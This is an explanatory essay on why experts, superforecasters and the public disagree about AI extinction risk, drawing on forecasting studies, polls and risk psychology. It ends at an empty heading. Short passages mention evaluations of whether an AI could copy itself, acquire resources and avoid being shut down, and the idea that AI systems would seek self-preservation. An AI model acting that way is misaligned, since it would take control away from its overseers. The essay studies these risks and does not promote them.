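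AI experts and superforecasters continued to disagree about the risk from AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

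By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models went on to achieve in three standard tests, while the superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%.

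Each result was therefore two to three and a half times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but the three results are not independent evidence, because all three probably reflect language models improving faster than expected. Someone can also be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

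### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the case for worrying about AI, and had discussed it too briefly among dozens of other questions. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a new project on AI alone. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Most of the second group came through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, or through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

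The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in which sceptics and worried participants wrote out their reasons, argued online, and held video calls where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

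Measured in log-odds, each group's median moved only 3 to 5% of the way towards the other's, although the worried group seems to have conceded far more. Some of that movement came from outside events rather than persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

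Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because by the end each side could list most of the other's best arguments. However, when the sceptics summarised the case for worry, they left out the worried group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics themselves argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side treated the outcome it expected as the default and the other outcome as requiring a chain of unlikely steps.

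The two groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest, as their median answers to other questions show.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
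| Will AI cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI replace people as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and both thought it might well end badly. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Many sceptics still considered their own risk estimates alarmingly high. One said governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

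Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Part of the reason is mathematical. A fair reasoner cannot expect their estimate to rise on average, so a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot also think it more than 10% likely that they will end up above 1%.

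Each group expected to learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics would raise their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI to 1% if superforecasters came to put it at 5% or more. The worried group would lower theirs to 6% if three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, though loyalty could also explain the pattern.

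The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so their stubbornness is weak evidence of how experts with less settled opinions respond to argument. Many participants on both sides also stressed the uncertainty of forecasting several decades ahead. Most research on forecasting skill covers political questions that are settled within two years.

### Where the arguments divide

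Most disagreements about AI seem not to be about present facts, which people can often look up. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) used language models to analyse what guests had said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. The models divided each argument into steps and labelled each step as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared 87 reassuring conclusions about existential risk with 106 alarming ones, pair by pair, to find the steps on which the arguments contradicted each other.

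Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40% of the basic disagreements, forecasts for 26%, current facts for 19% and value judgements for 11%. Current facts made up a larger share of the steps in the arguments, at 39%. The study compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control a superintelligent machine indefinitely. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that good AI systems will contain the harm done by bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and points out that extinction would leave no second chance.

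One interviewer chose whom to invite, and the people interviewed may have had reasons they did not mention. The study also relied on language models to determine what counted as a contradiction, but two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. The main result also fits the eight-week collaboration, where participants disagreed mostly about how AI would develop and what it would do.

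Knowing what experts disagree about can help a listener decide what to read. If two experts differ over whether a dangerous AI would show warning signs before it could do serious harm, another survey of expert opinion will not help the listener much, but evidence about how existing systems misbehave might.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

People who worry about AI often suspect that sceptics have not read enough. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those who received the survey. Some knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of these, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

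Only about 23% of respondents knew the term that well, so the 15% amounts to about four people. Other links were weaker. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. (The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the idea. In fact, 21% knew it well or fairly well.)

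Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the cause could equally run the other way, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. A person's job could also explain both their familiarity with the subject and their concern. People who go to work on AI safety learn the vocabulary and acquire worried colleagues, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship. Knowing a subject's terms can go with believing in it, whether or not it is true. For example, people who can define a trine, an angle between two planets, are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology.

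The most worried respondents knew slightly less about some standard machine learning techniques, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they do not understand how AI works.

To learn whether knowledge shapes opinions or the reverse, researchers have to change what people know and see whether their opinions change too. Field tried this by randomly giving each participant one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the data were too weak to show that any passage had an effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, and five minutes of reading teaches far less than years of study.

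The eight-week collaboration was a stronger test. Its sceptics read a long series of essays on the dangers of AI and questioned specialists, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance of the arguments does not explain their scepticism, though it might explain that of an engineer who has never come across them.

### Why each side thinks the other is biased

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments about AI. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Psychologists would have predicted both reactions. In a 1996 essay, Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described "naive realism", people's conviction that they see the world as it is. People with this conviction expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. If someone keeps disagreeing, they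 decide that that person is uninformed, irrational or biased.

Ross and Ward describe an experiment in which Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would name the song. The tappers predicted about half the time, but listeners named only 3 songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only knocks. Someone who has thought about an argument for years may likewise overestimate how convincing it is to a person hearing it for the first time.

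People also notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency that Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Ross named the bias blind spot in 2002. In their surveys, students rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than their classmates or the average American, and airport travellers rated themselves as less prone than their fellow travellers. In another study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read about how people flatter themselves in such ratings, and most still insisted that their own ratings were accurate. In a third, participants took a test, learned their scores and then judged how good the test was. They thought a partner's score had biased the partner's judgement but that their own judgement was objective.

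Pronin and her colleagues later suggested that people use different evidence to judge their own bias and other people's. They search their own thoughts for signs of bias and find none, because bias mostly works unnoticed, but they judge other people by their behaviour and interests. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability had bias blind spots at least as large as everyone else's.

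Sincere experts on both sides are likely to call their opponents biased no matter who is right, so the accusation alone is almost no evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

### Splitting the difference or standing firm

Philosophers call two people peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, and have asked what someone should do on learning that a peer disagrees. In an example by David Christensen, two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes for a shared meal. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so neither has grounds for thinking that the other made the mistake. Christensen concludes that both should become much less confident in their answers.

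Adam Elga defended a strict version of this, the equal-weight view. On this view, if you thought beforehand that you and a peer were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, you should still think so afterwards. If you always favoured your own answer instead, then after a hundred disagreements you would conclude, without checking any of the answers, that you had been right more often than your peer and so were the better judge.

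Thomas Kelly objected that the equal-weight view treats good and bad reasoning alike. Even if one person has judged the evidence correctly and the other has made a mistake, both are supposed to settle on an opinion halfway between theirs, as if the original evidence no longer mattered. On Kelly's steadfast view, the person who judged the evidence correctly may keep her opinion.

Suppose Anna and Ben are peers who have studied the same evidence about AI. Anna puts the danger at 20% and Ben at 0.12%, the final medians in the collaboration. On the equal-weight view, both should move to about 10%, or to 1.7% if they average log-odds instead of probabilities. On Kelly's view, both should believe what the evidence supports. If that is 20%, Anna should stay where she is and Ben should move to 20%. Kelly later softened his view to allow that a peer's disagreement is itself some evidence of a mistake.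 Anna and Ben might then both settle at 15%, which is closer than the simple average to what the original evidence supports.

Kelly's view does not entitle everyone to stand firm, though people who want to keep their opinions may take it that way. It is also hard to apply. If Ben has misjudged the evidence, he will sincerely think it supports 0.12%, and will feel just as entitled to keep that estimate as Anna does to keep hers of 20%.

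The equal-weight view is easier to follow but only applies to peers, and people can always deny that an opponent is one. Elga himself thought that opponents in a long-running dispute, such as the one over abortion, often disagree about so many related questions that neither should count the other as a peer. The same may be true of AI, where the two sides also disagree about how fast the world changes and how far to trust a long argument. As a safeguard, Christensen requires that the reason for discounting someone's view not depend on the reasoning in dispute. If one friend had said that each diner owed $450, more than the whole bill, the other could fairly have concluded that she had made a mistake. Ben cannot dismiss Anna merely because 20% seems absurd to him, since they disagree about whether it is absurd. A worse track record would be a fair reason to discount someone's view, but the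 tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Most listeners, unlike Anna and Ben, have not studied the evidence. They have no judgement of their own to stand by, so even Kelly's view would not justify choosing a side. Unless they have an independent reason to trust one expert more, they should give weight to both.

### Arguments that reach the listener

Settling the question by reading both sides is also difficult, because the people who care most write the most. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason to spend their lives saying so, while those who disagree usually spend their time on other things.

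Suppose 1,000 people understand some danger well, and 100 of them are worried about it. Thirty of the worried people and nine of the other 900 write about the danger. A reader who finds every article will see that 77% of the writers are worried, although 90% of the people who understand the danger are not.

The quality of the arguments on each side can also mislead a reader. Worried people may found organisations, work on their arguments full time and prepare an answer to every common objection. The few unworried people who reply often have another motive, such as dislike of the worriers or opposition to their politics, and may write carelessly or with contempt. The reader may then wrongly conclude that the sceptics have no good arguments, because the people who could have made them saw no reason to reply.

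The side with more motivation to write can still be right. The scientists who warned that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer had more reason to write than people who saw no problem, and they were correct. The imbalance can also reverse when a precaution threatens an industry's profits, because the industry can then pay for polished reassurance, as fossil fuel companies did over climate change.

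If a motivated group would have produced many polished arguments whether or not it was right, their number and polish are poor evidence, but the arguments themselves still count. An estate agent can list ten attractive features of almost any house, so a buyer learns little from the length of her list. He can still check whether the roof is new, and he can notice that she never mentions the garden, which she surely would have if it were any good.

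Listeners can allow for the imbalance by comparing the best argument on each side rather than counting arguments. They can also look for projects that paid people to study the question regardless of what they concluded. The institute paid participants in its collaboration by the hour, so the sceptics produced far more careful reasoning than they probably would have unpaid. On a smaller scale, listeners can ask someone who understands the technology but has never written about it why they aren't worried.

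## Recognising when a warning is believed too readily

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the worried group because its members were alarmed about AI. At the end of the eight-week collaboration, their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. In October 2025, a Yahoo and YouGov poll reportedly found that 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, most Americans were more alarmed than the worried group.

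That answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is in denial. Psychologists have studied the opposite problem since the 1970s, when many engineers could not understand why people were so afraid of nuclear power.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, listed in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*. For example, participants judged whether people take a risk voluntarily and can control it, whether it is new, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. In this approach, called the psychometric method, researchers average the ratings for each hazard, use factor analysis to find characteristics that tend to rise and fall together, and combine each group of characteristics into a single score.

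Slovic reviewed the results in *Perception of risk* (1987) and described two main groups of characteristics, "dread" and "unknown". A hazard scores high on dread if people find it terrifying, uncontrollable, deadly and capable of killing many at once. The unknown group covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they generally considered it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

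Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of all nine scales. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while a panel of 15 experts ranked it 20th. The experts rated it much the same as everyone else on the nine scales, agreeing that it was unfamiliar and dreaded, but their risk rankings mostly followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year.

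The public's ranking was therefore not necessarily a mistake. People may reasonably want more protection from a danger they did not choose and cannot escape. Dread causes a bias only if it also makes them think an accident is more probable, and people can dread an event without thinking it likely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* notes that people dread nuclear war but consider it fairly improbable.

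Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, later collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the same scales. The nine characteristics accounted for about 82% of the variation in how risky people thought each source was on average. Most of the pattern came from a single factor resembling dread. Newness and unfamiliarity had formed a clear second factor for Slovic, but here they did not, and they partly overlapped with the first.

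Other studies examine AI in more detail but use fewer scales. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how AI experts and the public weigh its risks against its benefits, and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares Germany with China. None of these studies included a question specifically about extinction. Extinction caused by AI would presumably score badly on almost all nine scales, so people might find it frightening even if the evidence for it were weak.

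### The affect heuristic

People also tend to think that things they like are safe and things they dislike are dangerous. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it. This would explain why people who think a technology is very risky usually also think it has few benefits.

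In reality, the relationship probably runs the other way. Governments tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain legal are mostly useful. Someone who learns that a legal product has almost no benefits should, if anything, conclude that it is safer than they thought.

To test the idea, the researchers asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had to answer each question within 5.2 seconds, which left them less time to reason and should have made them rely more on their feelings. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it. That difference was only borderline significant, even on a one-tailed test. The time limit was also mild, since the other students took only about a second longer per item.

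A second analysis of the answers gave a clearer result. For each item, the researchers checked whether the students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. This link was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 with the time limit and 0.07 without it. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people information designed to make a technology such as nuclear power seem more or less appealing, and their judgements of both its risks and its benefits changed accordingly.

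A person's general opinion of AI could affect their reaction to a warning in the same way. Someone who dislikes AI because it imitates artists' work may find it easier to believe that AI will kill everyone, though the imitation is hardly evidence for that. Someone who enjoys using AI may find the same warning absurd.

### Reports of hazard and reports of safety

*Better Negative than Positive* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) reports three studies of how people react to research on health risks. People trusted findings of danger more than findings of little danger, however credible the source was. Their confidence increased with the size of the reported risk. They also trusted animal tests of a food additive more when the tests suggested it was harmful to people than when they suggested it was harmless.

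Giving a finding of harm more weight than a finding of no harm may be partly fair. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of detecting a real harm and a 5% chance of finding one that does not exist. A finding of harm then multiplies the odds of danger by 10, while a finding of no harm divides them by only about 1.9. Small studies often miss real harms, so readers are right to be less impressed when one finds no harm. But this does not justify trusting a study more because it reports a larger danger.

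In 2014, Daniel Fessler, Anne Pisor and Carlos Navarrete found that Americans were more inclined to believe statements about hazards than statements about benefits. The difference was greatest among people who thought the world was a dangerous place. They also found that hazards outnumbered benefits in a collection of urban legends and in supernatural beliefs from many cultures. They suggested that evolution had favoured this credulity, because ignoring a true report of a snake does more harm than heeding a false one. That difference in harm is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't make the report more likely to be true.

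These results seem to contradict the experiments in which people resisted bad news, such as the one where participants kept retesting themselves for an enzyme deficiency. People may react differently depending on whom the news is about. People who hear that an additive is harmful can stop eating it and blame the manufacturer, but they can do neither when they hear that they are ill. In the update task, too, the bias was clearest in people's beliefs about their own risks. Alternatively, people may examine bad news more closely than good news, and so reject it when the evidence is poor and accept it when the evidence is good.

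A warning about AI resembles the news about the additive in some ways, because it concerns the world and somebody else is to blame. But the remedy may require people to give up far more than changing brands would, which gives them a reason to resist. Neither set of experiments shows which effect is stronger.

### How fear spreads

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why the public sometimes becomes very worried about risks that technical experts consider minor. They argued that journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours alter a message as they pass it on, which can make the danger seem greater or smaller.

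Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested this with 154 people in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read a balanced set of articles about nuclear energy or food additives and wrote a message to the next person, who wrote one to the next, and so on to the eighth. Negative statements eventually dominated. Across the whole chain, they made up 74% of the statements about nuclear energy and 65% of those about additives. Participants' estimates of risk rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale.

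The messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain and those about additives did not. But the two trends did not differ significantly when the researchers compared them directly, so the results don't establish that dread speeds up the process.

Each chain split in two at the sixth person, and in one branch that person also read the original articles. Reading them reduced distortion considerably, but the messages about nuclear energy stayed more negative than those at the start of the chain. Only seven people per topic received the articles at this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People who already knew more about a subject passed on less negative messages.

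*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) describes a real chain of this kind. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, had assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction for the sake of a calculation. Ten years later, a group called the Global Priorities Project wrote that the review had "suggested" this figure, and that if it was correct, the average person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a road accident. The Atlantic built an article around the comparison. A critic on Tumblr then traced the figure back to its source, and both the project and the magazine issued corrections, though the magazine's correction misstated the figure as .01.

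A chance of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century. That would be alarming if someone had measured the risk, but nobody had, and readers of The Atlantic had no obvious reason to suspect this.

Fear can also spread without anyone distorting a message. In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described one way this happens, the availability cascade. People often judge how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, so when a few people talk about a danger, others find it more plausible and begin to talk about it themselves. Some join in because they take other people's concern as evidence, and others because they don't want to seem callous. Campaigners can start a cascade deliberately.

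Even careful reasoners can all come to believe a false warning by relying on each other's opinions. Suppose a hundred people begin with even odds that a technology is dangerous, and each has a private piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. They state their opinions in turn. If the first two say it is dangerous, the third should agree even if his own evidence is reassuring, because it is outweighed two to one. Everyone after him should agree for the same reason. If the technology is in fact safe, there is a 9% chance that the first two will both be wrong and that all hundred will call it dangerous. Their unanimous opinion is therefore only about 5.4 times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe, the same ratio as for the first two opinions alone.

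Research may not stop the process either. *Media Risk Bias Feedback*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that public worry determines which dangers researchers are funded to study. If twenty teams test a harmless additive, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find harm. If newspapers report only that result, the public will worry more, and researchers may get more money to study the additive.

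Calm can spread the same way, as in Yudkowsky's example of smoke in a waiting room, so unanimous reassurance calls for as much caution as unanimous alarm.

### What polls on AI and extinction measure

Polls have produced very different estimates of how many Americans expect AI to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults that April, partly to see whether a recent YouGov poll's results depended on how the questions were asked. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about the most likely causes of extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters.

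| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause extinction? (no time limit) | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely is this within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely is this within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | What is the single likeliest cause of extinction? | 4% chose AI |
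| YouGov, August 2025 | Which causes are likeliest? (up to three) | 16% included AI |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | Is AI likely to destroy humanity? | 53% likely |
| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Is extinction from AI likely? | 27% likely |

The time limit matters, since someone can expect AI to destroy humanity in a thousand years and still be untroubled about the next fifty. The answer options matter too, because a person who thinks the chance is one in ten might choose "somewhat likely" in one poll and "slightly likely" in another, and only the first answer would count towards the headline figure.

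Asking people which cause of human extinction is most likely does not measure whether they expect extinction. Someone can think AI will probably destroy humanity but leave it out because he thinks nuclear war will do so sooner, and someone who considers extinction almost impossible can still choose AI. In the August 2025 poll, 55% of respondents chose nuclear war, but that does not mean that 55% expect a nuclear war to kill everybody.

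The way a poll describes AI can also change the answers. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll put the figure at 48%. The two polls also offered different answer options, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

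Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In an American experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were. About 57% of another group agreed with the opposite statement. Pollsters who ask only whether AI is likely to destroy humanity may therefore exaggerate how many people think so. They could check by asking half of the respondents instead whether humanity is likely to survive AI.

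People may also hide their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what percentage of Americans they thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% gave that answer themselves. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit their own fears, or people may have overestimated how worried others were.

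The Argument surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, and the two polls may have worded the question differently, so it would be wrong to conclude that belief in extinction halved between October 2025 and mid-2026. Other attitudes to AI grew more negative over roughly the same period. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

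### The gap between belief and concern

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Another 25% called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% both expected extinction and gave AI priority, so about two thirds of the voters who gave AI priority did not think extinction was likely. They may have been thinking of their jobs, since 79% of Americans in Gallup's survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

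A voter who ranks AI third may care a great deal, though The Argument's headline says the 25% "don't care". Others may think politicians can do nothing about it. Some may never have considered the question before the pollster asked, so their answers hardly count as beliefs. Researchers can distinguish these groups only by asking separate questions about belief, worry and priority. Rethink Priorities asked about worry separately and found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than expecting extinction did.

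Sandman, a risk communication consultant, distinguishes between hazard, which is how much harm a risk is likely to do, and outrage, which is how much it upsets people. In his example, one danger kills 50 people a year scattered across a country, while another has a one in ten chance of killing all 5,000 people in a neighbourhood within a decade. The expected number of deaths is the same, but people usually find only the second unacceptable.

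Extinction ought to cause a lot of outrage, since it would be catastrophic, unfamiliar and memorable. Sandman lists several reasons why it often doesn't. People feel that they can do nothing about it and that it is not their responsibility, or they round a very small probability down to zero. They may also be more upset by the proposed precautions than by the risk. He adds that some people are so frightened they go into denial. That may be true of some, but it is hard to test, because an observer can then treat both fear and calm as signs of fear.

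Sandman also believes that people mostly think a risk is serious because they are upset, rather than the other way round. He bases this on forty years of consulting, and the experiments on the affect heuristic give it some support. But the polls on AI do not fit it well, since many people seem to call extinction likely without being very upset.

People may also give extinction a low priority because they don't consider it much worse than other disasters. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought extinction was the worst. But only about 23% of a group of Americans thought the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80%. Philosophers who care about future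 generations often say losing the last 20% would be much worse than losing the first 80%, because no one could be born afterwards.

The answers depended heavily on what participants had in mind. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, almost half thought that the last 20% made the greater difference. When the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future, more than three quarters thought so. Participants given the original scenario, in which people were killed, may have been thinking mainly of the victims. Focusing on the victims is a judgement about what matters, so it does not show that they misjudged the probability of extinction.

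### Signs of believing too readily

Someone who has accepted a warning too readily may keep his new estimate after losing his reason for it. Suppose a reader of The Atlantic thought there was a 2% chance of extinction this century, and the comparison with car crashes alone raised that to 10%. When he reads the correction, he should go back to about 2%. If he stays at 10%, he needs other evidence to justify it.

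Someone who believes a warning too readily may also question only the studies that found no danger. If they ask who paid for those studies, they should ask the same about the ones that found danger.

Another sign that a listener believes a warning too readily is that he cannot name anything good about the technology. Sandman observes that hardly anyone in arguments about risk says that something is both very dangerous and very beneficial, though many things could be both. A listener who thinks AI could end humanity can ask whether it could also cure diseases. If he resents the question, his dislike of AI may be affecting his estimate of the danger.

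His plans may also show that he doesn't believe his own figure. A man who says AI will probably kill everyone within ten years, but pays extra into a pension he can't draw for thirty, may have picked up an opinion without thinking about what it implies. He may instead be saving in case he is wrong, or because his wife insists, so it is worth asking him why he does it.

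## Giving a warning so that it can be judged on its merits

A person who gives a warning can fail because her listeners dismiss a sound argument, or because they believe her for reasons that would have persuaded them just as well if the argument had been bad. Researchers have mostly studied the first failure, asking which messages change what people think and do. Much of their evidence comes from health campaigns.

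### How frightening messages work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat. In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach used fear appeals to encourage young adolescents to look after their teeth. The more frightening the message, the less the adolescents intended to follow its advice. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defences that Janis and Feshbach identified. People may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker and reject her arguments, or avoid the subject and play down the danger. However, *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers’ Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings* notes that in most later research, more frightening messages tended to be slightly more persuasive.

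In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model that could explain both results. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes its steps. A listener first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect him. If he thinks it is serious, he becomes frightened and considers whether the recommended action would work and whether he is capable of it. He tries to reduce the danger if he believes both, and otherwise tries to reduce his fear. For example, a driver who reads about deaths caused by texting while driving, but doubts he could stop, may decide that he can do it safely.

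A warning that AI could end humanity describes a threat that is as severe as any and would affect every listener. But one listener can do little about it. Witte's model therefore predicts that many people will calm themselves by deciding that AI is harmless. That would be a bias, because being unable to prevent a disaster does not make it less likely.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

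Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were less effective when they didn't assure people that they could do something about the threat. They did not find the backfire that some theorists had predicted for such messages. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting habit, such as exercise.

The dispute continues because the average effect of a warning can be positive even when some people react badly. Suppose a message moves 70% of people half a standard deviation towards its advice and the other 30% a fifth of a standard deviation away from it. The average effect is 0.29 standard deviations towards the advice, so the message looks like a success. Some smokers do seem to react badly. Those who doubted they could quit became less intent on quitting after they saw warnings. *Fear appeals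 to promote better health behaviors* reports that some researchers think fear appeals work only in very rare cases.

People may also change their minds without changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* quotes two psychologists who observed that fear alone does not determine whether people will "sell their stocks, listen to the weather report, or start running". In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, recommended against relying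 on fear alone and said that teaching people the skills they need would probably work better in most cases.

### Climate messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations* instead. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies on scales from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about eating less meat on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a laborious number-checking task, and the researchers had a tree planted for each page they finished.

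Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised support for climate policies the most, by 2.6 points. A deliberately gloomy message increased willingness to share the most, by 12.1%. Yet all three appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. The gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies among people who had started out sceptical or only moderately convinced.

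The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers allowed for the time spent, five other messages increased planting, but some of the reductions remained. The messages may also have made the problem seem too big for a few trees to matter, which would fit Witte's model. The effects on belief may have been small partly because participants already rated their belief at about 86 out of 100 on average.

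A speaker who judges her warning by how often people share it may therefore think it is working when it is discouraging them from acting. Her intuition may also mislead her, since in a related study neither academics nor members of the public accurately predicted how the messages would affect tree planting.

### Trials of warnings about AI

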